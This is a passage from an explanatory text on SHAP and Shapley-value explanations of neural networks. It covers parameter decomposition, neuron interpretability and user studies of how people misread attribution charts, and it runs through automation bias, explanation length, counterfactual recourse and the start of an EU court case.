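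*Parameter decomposition* studies a network's weights without treating each one as a separate part. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version and pointed out that reading the raw parameters assumes individual units are the right way to divide up a network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, note that a network's parameters are one long list with no obvious divisions. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), learns the divisions from the network's behaviour.

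VPD decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of *subcomponents*. A subcomponent detects one pattern in a layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. Network A's first layer has two natural subcomponents. One sends the sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the first unit, and the other sends $x_3$ to the second. For the input (1,1,0), the second subcomponent is unnecessary because $x_3$ is 0. For (1,0,1), the first is unnecessary because the first unit is off with or without it.

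VPD trains the subcomponents to be simple and to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded ones, completely or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged. An earlier method tested random combinations, which can miss a rare one that changes the output a lot. VPD instead searches for the combinations that change the output most and trains the subcomponents to reduce that change. A Shapley value doesn't rule out such large effects, because it is an average over coalitions and can be close to zero even if the effect in some of them is large.

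Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. Most subcomponents had an interpretable role. For example, two of them together detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". In the attention layers, subcomponents typically spanned several heads, which suggests that single heads are not always the right players for a Shapley calculation either. As a further test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the expected effect. These results are evidence that the approach can work, but not that it is practical for the largest language models, which have more than 10,000 times as many parameters.

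### Individual neurons in 2026

Giving a hidden unit a credit of 6 is useful only if someone can find out what the unit does. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

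Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish this view but rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examines each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each side a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

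These figures are preliminary and depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one concept. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" later in training, and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one concept being extended, but a stricter judge might count several.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons matter at once in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the alternatives were random passages.

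A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or word fragment) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 entries would be too long for anyone to read, even if every neuron had a clear description.

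Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

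They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so removing neurons one at a time would miss most of those involved. Shapley values could detect them, because many coalitions already lack the other neurons, but would divide the credit among the whole group. A developer who sees only many small values could easily conclude that none of the neurons matters.

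### Matching the object to the question

A rejected loan applicant can change only the input, so attributions to hidden units do not help them. Input attributions are also enough for a developer who suspects that a model depends on a forbidden column, as long as they check by changing that column.

Hidden units are the right components to analyse when the goal is to detect or suppress a behaviour inside a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neuron Shapley is a reasonable way to choose candidates for removal when the goal is a measurable quantity such as accuracy. The decisive test is to remove the chosen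 units and measure both the unwanted behaviour and the rest of the network's performance on data not used to choose them.

Weights are the right thing to examine when asking what training has changed. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If the knowledge stays hidden on a given input, input attributions could not reveal it unless one of the coalitions happened to bring it out.

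## What people do with Shapley explanations

Researchers need separate experiments to test whether people understand a Shapley explanation and whether it helps them make better decisions. A loan officer can understand every bar in a SHAP chart and decide no better than before, or misread the chart and still decide well because the model's score alone was enough.

### Data scientists and planted faults

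In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so a set of charts can show the whole model directly.

The researchers had built six common problems into the data and the questions. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions spike at 38. Only four participants remarked on this. Two columns also held the same information about education, which can make each look less important than it is. Only three participants noticed anything odd about them. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

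Some participants used the charts to explain away the faults. One SHAP user ran a separate test on age, got the same pattern and concluded, "All's good!" The test matched the SHAP chart because both reflected the same faulty data. Others trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they did not rate it significantly less ready to deploy. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying it.

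Among users of both tools combined, only 5.6% could accurately describe the axis that shows the attributions for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. SHAP users made more mistakes on simple questions about the charts, but this doesn't show that Shapley values are harder to understand, because the two groups saw different charts of different models. The SHAP charts were for a model made of boosted decision trees, not a neural network. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

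### Reading a contribution as a direction

People without technical training made a more specific mistake with a neural network. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a three-layer network on six features of a person's credit history, such as the share of payments made on time. The network gave each applicant for a higher credit-card limit a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant approval.

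Nine people, none with formal training in machine learning, studied the score of 31 that the network gave to an applicant called Alex. They saw three explanations, one at a time. One was a SHAP chart. The second was a counterfactual explanation, which lists changes to the input that would have produced a different output. The third was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which shows how the score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Participants answered the same four questions from each explanation, although none of the three could answer all of them:

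| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this feature's current value raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would increasing this feature raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to get a score of 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

All nine people read the SHAP bars as intended, taking a bar's size as the feature's importance and its sign as the effect of the feature's current value. But four also used the bars to predict what would happen if a feature changed. One saw three negative bars and concluded that Alex's values for those features were too low and should be raised. That inference fails even for a function as simple as $|x|$.

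The other explanations led to similar mistakes. All nine participants judged a feature's importance from the shape of its ICE curve, and seven assumed the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important. They rarely concluded that an explanation lacked the answer. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", meaning that reading them correctly depends on details the explanation doesn't show.

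### Why more explanations did not correct it

The participants next saw a dashboard with all three explanations, which together could answer every question. Many still used the one they found most intuitive for every question. One had inferred importance from the ICE curves, thought the SHAP chart matched, and took this as confirmation that the inference was valid. Another could not make sense of the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart and relied only on ICE.

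A chatbot did not solve the problem either. Participants typed questions, and a language model chose an explanation method that could answer them. Participants got the right information but often still misunderstood the original explanation. One who looked at a chart of average importance across applicants found it "very confusing" that the ranking differed from the one in Alex's chart. The chatbot had not explained why one applicant's chart cannot show what matters for everyone.

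Nine people are too few to estimate how common these mistakes are, so Xuan and colleagues ran an online experiment with 316 people. Each participant saw either SHAP charts or ICE plots and was in one of three groups. The first group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. The second could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation was not enough to answer their question and why. The third group's chatbot did the same and then supplied an explanation that was enough.

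Everyone practised on two applicants and then, without the chatbot, answered ten questions about two new ones. Every question offered the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the ten. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limit | Chatbot also gives another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
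| SHAP, not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Random guessing would have scored about 28% on the questions SHAP could not answer, and people who had only the chart did no better than chance at recognising its limits. Telling people about the limit raised scores by 21 percentage points, and also giving them another explanation raised scores by a further 16. Both gains were statistically significant, but even the best group missed a third of these questions.

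The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the first group. They also had to ask at least ten questions, so part of their advantage may come from practice. The two chatbot groups took almost equally long, which makes the comparison between them more convincing. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose too, so the chatbots did not simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" every time. The test came straight after the practice, so it did not measure whether the improvement lasts.

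Participants may also have made some errors by relying on common sense. Most people expect a higher share of on-time payments to raise a credit score, and they might give that answer whatever the chart shows. Participants were instructed to use only the explanation, but people reading a real rejection letter are not.

The groups differed greatly in accuracy but not significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand, so asking people whether they understand a SHAP chart is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had 20 people use KernelSHAP in no-code software, and 16 completed the task of producing and analysing an explanation. The ten novices tended to rate the software's explanations more highly than the ten experts did, and the experts more often found them incomplete. Novices may be less likely to notice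 what is missing.

About three-quarters of the questions that people typed into the chatbots of Xuan and colleagues could not be answered from the displayed explanation. With SHAP, the most common of these was what the applicant could change. Anyone who sends a SHAP chart to a rejected applicant should expect this question, state beside the chart that the bars do not show what to change, and provide the network's output for changed inputs.

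### Decisions with and without attributions

The experiments by Xuan and colleagues tested understanding, whereas *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* measured decisions. Its 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on pregnancy risk, credit, income and card fraud. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, although most of the others knew machine learning well or moderately well.

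For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the case's data. In most reviews they also saw a chart of the four largest Shapley attributions, with short sentences describing them, while a control condition had no explanation. The charts used eight value functions in random order. Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, reported weak, moderate or strong confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The analysis adjusted for case difficulty and the participant's experience.

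The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. An odds ratio divides the odds in one condition by the odds in another, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose someone without an explanation reports strong confidence in 40% of cases, which is odds of 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 raises those odds by 58% to 1.05, which is a probability of 51%, an increase of 11 percentage points.

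In the table, the accuracy and confidence ratios compare each value function with a baseline of no explanation. The clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation.

| Value function | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal, whole rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
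| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Rows selected by model output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No value function reliably changed accuracy, and none made the typical review faster. But the uncertainty is large. For conditional values, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.4. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, conditional values could have changed that to anything from 73% to 85%, so a modest benefit is still possible.

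Confidence rose most with conditional values, counterfactual values and the baseline of averages. Ordinary marginal values and uniform random values had little or no measurable effect, so the paper's summary is too strong when it states that explanations "consistently" increased confidence.

Participants, however, found marginal values clearest when each feature was drawn separately, even though this makes the problem of unrealistic inputs worse than drawing whole rows does. They were confused when the background rows were selected by the model's output, such as a background of accepted applicants. Such a background may therefore need a clearer presentation even when it is the right comparison for the question.

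The displayed attributions also contained estimation error. A trained neural network computed them in a single pass, as FastSHAP does, and the researchers compared its results with long KernelSHAP runs. The two methods ranked the same feature as most important in 80% of cases on average for marginal values, 63% for conditional values and 53% for counterfactual values. Conditional and counterfactual explanations, which raised confidence most, were therefore the most likely to show the wrong feature at the top.

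The study measured how concentrated an explanation was by adding up the absolute values of the attributions and dividing by the square root of the sum of their squares. If one feature gets all 8 points of credit, this ratio is 8/8 = 1, and if four features get 2 points each, it is 8/4 = 2. A lower ratio means a sparser explanation, with the credit concentrated on fewer features.

The paper reports a negative association between sparsity and confidence and concludes that sparser explanations made people less confident. But with the ratio as defined, a negative association means that people were more confident when the credit was concentrated. The paper's conclusion would be right if the researchers had reversed the sign before the analysis, but the paper doesn't mention a reversal. Participants also saw only the four largest attributions, so they could not see how the rest of the credit was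 spread. This result therefore does not support choosing either long or short explanations over the other.

### What carries over to neural networks

The models in these reviews were logistic regressions and boosted trees. People cannot tell from a bar chart which kind of model produced it, so the effects on confidence and clarity probably carry over to neural networks on similar tabular data. Misreadings carry over too, since Kaur and colleagues found them with boosted trees and Xuan and colleagues found them with a neural network.

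The effect on accuracy is harder to generalize to other models, because it depends on what the attributions reveal about a particular model's mistakes. Logistic regression is a favourable case for Shapley values because its log-odds are a sum of separate effects, with no interactions for marginal attributions of the log-odds to leave out. A neural network's attributions can leave out a great deal, so there is no reason to expect them to improve accuracy more.

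The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to images or language. Someone looking at a network's attributions for a photograph of a horse can compare them with the picture and see that they fall on a watermark, but an analyst looking at 54 columns of transaction data has no such check.

### Confidence and automation bias

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* treats higher confidence without higher accuracy as a warning sign of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The bias varies in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

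Greater confidence does not establish automation bias, since a person can feel surer without following the model more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure, which counts how often someone reaches the right answer and then abandons it after receiving wrong advice. The 37 participants made only one decision per case, so their data cannot provide this count. They were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth, but they could have followed the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both people and models.

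Overall accuracy can hide the bias. Suppose a model's yes-or-no advice is right 80% of the time, and a person who rejects it chooses the other answer.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Explanation makes the advice more persuasive | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Explanation helps to catch errors | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Both explanations raise accuracy from 74% to 80%, but the first does so by making people defer to the model, even when it is wrong. If the model later became less reliable, this persuasive explanation would do harm. Following the model every time would also give 80%. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy cannot distinguish the two explanations.

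According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. People were no more accurate with the explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

Explanations do not always have this effect. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared AI advice alone with AI advice plus explanations about fairness. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the explanations and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence did not change significantly either. These explanations had a different purpose from a list of attributions, so the result counts more against general claims about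 explanations than against claims about SHAP.

The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have little reason to check advice carefully. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. The confidence results may not apply to professional fraud teams, since only five of the 37 participants behind them came from one.

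### Studies with clinicians

Doctors and nurses have expertise and a stake in the outcome, but most clinical studies of SHAP are small. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support systems. Over 80% used methods such as SHAP that explain a trained model from the outside, and studies typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians.

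A study of that size can miss a useful effect. Suppose two groups have 12 clinicians each, and every clinician judges ten cases and is right about 80% of the time. Even if all 240 judgments were independent, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of 5 percentage points. An improvement of less than about 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Several recent clinical studies report positive results, mostly about users' opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that combined SHAP values with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. All 12 saw the same reports, and no comparison group saw the prediction alone, so the ratings cannot separate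 the effect of the SHAP values from that of the text. They also do not show whether the cardiologists would notice a wrong diagnosis.

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* asked five clinicians to rate SHAP explanations of a model that predicts whether diabetes will go into remission. They generally found the explanations understandable, partly because the top features matched their clinical experience. The researchers rightly warn that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. Agreement with experience can also mislead, because a familiar list of features makes a prediction seem plausible even when it is wrong for that patient.

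*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports a benefit from SHAP explanations at a hospital that used AI to draw up nurses' work schedules. The hospital gave one hour of training on the system. Of 156 nurses, 82 regularly looked at the explanations, and those who looked more often were more satisfied (correlation 0.46). Nurses' comments suggested that the explanations helped reduce conflict over the schedules.

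Satisfaction is a more relevant outcome for a schedule than for a diagnosis, because explanations of a schedule are partly meant to help staff accept it. But the correlation does not show that the explanations caused the satisfaction, since satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them. The researchers also did not test whether the nurses read the attributions correctly, and a nurse who misunderstands a chart could be satisfied with an unfair schedule as a result.

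Clinicians often ask for several explanations together. In interviews with cardiovascular professionals for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, eight favoured combining methods, ideally with SHAP as a quick overview and counterfactual explanations for predictions that seemed uncertain. One suggested showing SHAP by default and letting users click for more. Combining the methods would give clinicians the information they want about possible changes, but the dashboard used by Xuan and colleagues also combined them, and its users carried their misreadings from one chart to the next. Medical training might help clinicians avoid this, although it does not cover Shapley values.

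Presentation can affect which explanations people prefer as much as the method does. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP and a simpler method called Occlusion-1 with medical students and the general public, and found that much of the apparent preference for Occlusion-1 came from its text format. A hospital that compares a SHAP chart with a written explanation from another method may therefore learn only which format its staff prefer.

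A useful clinical trial would record each doctor's judgment before any advice, then show some doctors the prediction alone and others the same prediction with its SHAP values. Some of the advice would need to be wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used both safe and unsafe AI recommendations in a study of 19 intensive-care physicians (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). With enough cases of each kind, a trial could measure how often the attributions help doctors reject bad advice and how often they lead them to abandon a correct judgment.

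## Making an explanation short enough to act on

Even an exact SHAP explanation can be too long to act on. In one test from *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), each SHAP explanation gave positive attributions to between 59 and 90 of 478 features, which is more than a security analyst can easily use when deciding whether to block a connection.

An individual attribution can also be meaningless on its own. A value of 0.002 for one pixel, or for the word fragment "ment", may be exact, but nobody can compare it with anything they know. A list of attributions also does not show what to change. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who give a ranked list of influential variables to decision-makers who want to know how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention.

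*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates two conditions for a useful explanation. The explanation must accurately reflect the model, and that accuracy must lead to human understanding. Better sampling improves only accuracy. Shortening and rewording an explanation can make it easier to understand, but doing so always leaves something out or adds something.

### How long is too long

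Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured how the length of an explanation affects its readers. Participants read two, six or ten lines of rules about an imaginary alien's food preferences or medical treatment, and judged whether a recommendation followed from them. Each extra line added an average of 3.8 seconds to responses about food and 3.3 seconds to those about medicine, so ten lines took about half a minute longer than two. Participants also rated longer lists lower. The paper reports little effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed and the analysis left out people who failed the practice questions.

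A short explanation can be easier to understand without improving decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. Participants who saw two features and their weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

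One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because each bathroom added $350,000. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference essentially disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Weights differ from attributions, but a reader of either has to combine several numbers, and a warning about an unusual input may be a better use of space than another bar in an attribution chart.

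Newer but weaker evidence suggests a limit of about eight entries. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the largest share of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts per explanation, and accuracy was highest with at most eight. But showing more does not always hurt. *CoAX* (2026) simulated human users of a model that predicts wine quality. Showing more attributes of each wine lowered the simulated users' understanding when they had no explanation, but raised it when they had attributions. None of these studies tested how the length of a SHAP chart affects people's decisions, so eight is only a starting point for tests with the intended readers.

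### Showing only the largest attributions

Suppose a network has 20 features, three with attributions of 1.0 and seventeen with attributions of 0.3. A chart of the top three shows 3.0 points and leaves out 5.1. A reader could easily conclude that those three features explain the score, although they account for only 37% of its difference from the background.

SHAP's default ten-row chart avoids part of this problem. It would show nine features separately and merge the other eleven into a bar of 3.3, the longest on the chart. A merged bar can also be misleadingly short. If ten of the seventeen small attributions were +0.3 and seven were −0.3, the remainder in a top-three chart would be 0.9, even though the hidden features add 3.0 and subtract 2.1. A better chart would give the number of hidden features and their positive and negative totals separately.

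*φ-Table* (2025) measured what is lost when a table summarises a random forest's overall behaviour using only its top three, five or seven SHAP features. Tables with more features usually matched the forest better, and the largest gain often came between three and five. On two datasets, the larger tables matched better but had more ambiguous or more variable coefficients.

The logic-based method compared with SHAP on 5G traffic shortens the list by searching for a minimal set of features that is enough to guarantee the decision. In one test, its sets had 4 to 6 features, while SHAP gave positive attributions to 16 to 20. But where SHAP gave positive attributions to 59 to 90 features, the minimal sets still had 27 to 41. A decision can also have several minimal sets, so an explanation that shows only one leaves out the others.

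Another option is to train the model on only a few features, so that the explanation can show them all. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one on customers leaving a telephone company and one on smoking. They then trained random forests on five features, chosen either for predictive value alone or for both predictive value and clarity. On the smoking data, considering clarity replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine with age and weight. It changed balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) by less than 0.2 percentage points on both datasets.

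Sixty people compared pairs of short texts based on the two models' SHAP values. They found the text with clearer features easier to understand in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data. Another 59 people rated the texts on a scale from 10 to 50, and the differences of 1.0 and 0.1 points were not significant. Neither measure tested what people had understood.

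The comparison also leaves out the accuracy lost by using only five features. On the smoking data, forests with all 24 features reached a balanced accuracy of 83%, compared with about 75.5% for forests with five. The training settings differed, so the gap is approximate, but it is much larger than the loss from choosing clearer features. The telephone data showed no such drop from using only five features.

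### Grouping features

Merging related features shortens an explanation without leaving any feature out. For example, it might combine three bank balances into "savings", or the fragments of a word into the whole word. The two ways to calculate a group's attribution can give different results.

Merging two features can change the attribution of a third, even when the network and the input stay the same. For example, for the function $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ with input (1,1,1) and baseline (0,0,0), each feature has a Shapley value of 2, so the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 4. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are treated as one player, neither that player nor $x_3$ can change the output alone, so each gets 3. The attribution of $x_3$ therefore rises from 2 to 3.

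Both calculations are exact. With three players, $x_1$ or $x_2$ arrives last in two-thirds of the orderings, while with two players the merged pair arrives last in only half. The results can differ only if some interaction involves at least three features. In networks A, B and C, where no interaction involves more than two, adding and recomputing always give the same result. Anyone who presents an explanation with groups should state which calculation they used.

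Recomputing with five groups involves only 32 coalitions, and keeping correlated columns together produces fewer unrealistic inputs because they are always present or absent at the same time. Under either calculation, however, a group can hide opposite effects. If a group's two members have attributions of +3 and −3 and do not interact, the group gets zero and seems irrelevant.

A group's name can also slow readers down. In the experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, each newly defined concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds to response time. Participants were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules gave a concept's meaning where it applied instead of on a separate line. Most people know what "savings" means, but a label such as "financial stability index" would need a definition.

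### Larger units for images

Image explanations often group pixels into square patches or superpixels (small regions of similar colour), but both can cut an object into pieces. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) instead uses connected light or dark shapes as the players. It gives each shape one of eight sizes and a type such as "circle" or "elongated", replaces absent shapes with grey, and estimates the Shapley values with KernelSHAP. It can present the result as a heatmap, a waterfall plot or a sentence stating, for example, that a large elongated shape supports the prediction.

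The shapes can be nested, which affects how they share credit. Suppose a small circle lies inside a rectangle, and the network's output rises by 6 points whenever the circle is visible. Restoring either shape reveals the circle, so each gets 3 points, even though the rest of the rectangle contributes nothing.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested their heatmaps with 43 people and 150 photographs. Each person saw 20 images, masked to show only the region that one of four methods rated most important, and either picked the object from four options or answered "not sure".

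| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT, Shapley values for a hierarchy of regions | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP, Shapley values for rectangular regions | 81.6% |

Decision times did not differ significantly. When participants saw all four heatmaps beside the full photograph, they chose MorphoSHAP's as the best in 60% of trials. The paper reports 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 images each would make 860.

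The paper calls the guessing task "forward simulation", which normally means predicting what a model will do, but participants guessed what the photograph showed. If a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, a faithful explanation would leave only the watermark visible, and people would probably not guess "horse". The task therefore favours explanations that reveal recognisable objects, whether or not the network relied on them. The study also did not test the shape names, which are the method's main addition. In a separate check on traffic signs, the method found and named the correct shape 74% of the time.

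### Putting attributions into words

In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) present software that sends SHAP values, the chart and descriptions of the features to an OpenAI language model, which writes an explanation for a chosen type of reader. When they gave ChatGPT the charts without this context, it sometimes confused the predictor's average output with its output for the patient, so the software includes definitions of both.

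They tried it on a tree-based model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Seven people rated how well they understood each format on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Format | Five laypeople | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with contextual text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

Seven ratings are very weak evidence, and the study did not test whether anyone understood the prediction correctly. Even with the contextual text, the laypeople's average rating was only slightly above the middle of the scale.

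A more serious problem is that a patient cannot tell which parts of such a text come from the attributions and which come from the language model's general knowledge. One patient's level of the liver enzyme GGT had an attribution of +0.20, and the sample text suggests liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The attribution contains no information about alcohol. The text also goes through nine blood tests one by one, although the doctors said they preferred something concise.

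An explanation written from a fixed template cannot contain invented causes. Rossberg and colleagues use a template that states the prediction, lists the features that supported it in order of importance, and adds those that counted against it as a caveat. Developers who want a language model to write more freely should at least check every feature, sign and number in its text against the SHAP output, and delete any causal claim that the attributions do not establish.

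Experts who reviewed machine-setting recommendations for *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) skipped the attributions and looked for the recommendation. The revised explanations therefore open with one sentence on what to do, leave out raw SHAP values and round the figures, giving 165 bar instead of 166.8. The choice between words and pictures may matter less. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), all three formats for explaining an optimisation tool reduced mental demand, and the 213 participants' overall task load did not differ significantly between formats.

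### Stating what to change

A rejected applicant may want to know what would have led to acceptance. A counterfactual explanation answers this, usually by searching for the smallest sufficient change:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge t$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's data, $x'$ is the changed data, $t$ is the score needed for acceptance and $d$ measures the size of the change.

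Suppose an applicant with the input (0,0,1) scores 2 and needs 6. With an accepted applicant at (1,1,1) as the baseline, the Shapley values are −3, −3 and 0 in each of networks A, B and C. The changes needed for acceptance are different:

| Change to the applicant's data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $x_1$ to 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Set $x_2$ to 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Set both to 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In network B, either change is enough. Networks A and C require both, although in C one change brings the applicant within a point of acceptance.

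The "smallest" change depends on how one measures size. Suppose a score rises by 1 point for every €5,000 of income or €1,000 of savings. An applicant who needs 2 more points then needs either €10,000 more income or €2,000 more savings. The savings change is smaller in euros. But if incomes typically differ by €20,000 and savings by €1,000, the income change is smaller relative to those differences, because it is half the typical difference in income, while the savings change is twice the typical difference in savings. An applicant might find either change easier.

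A counterfactual gives the applicant *recourse*, a way to obtain a better decision, only under further assumptions. The applicant must be able to make the change, which rules out changes such as becoming younger. Making the change must not alter any features that the calculation holds fixed, as it would if taking a higher-paid job reset the length of employment. The bank must still be using the same model and threshold when the applicant reapplies. Even if the change leads to acceptance, it may not make the applicant more likely to repay.

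A counterfactual can be harder to understand than a feature-based explanation. In a loan task in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants understood counterfactuals significantly less well. Someone designing a rejection letter should test the wording of a counterfactual as carefully as they would a chart.

### What EU law requires

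The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) sets out what a person can demand after a fully automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it gave her also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

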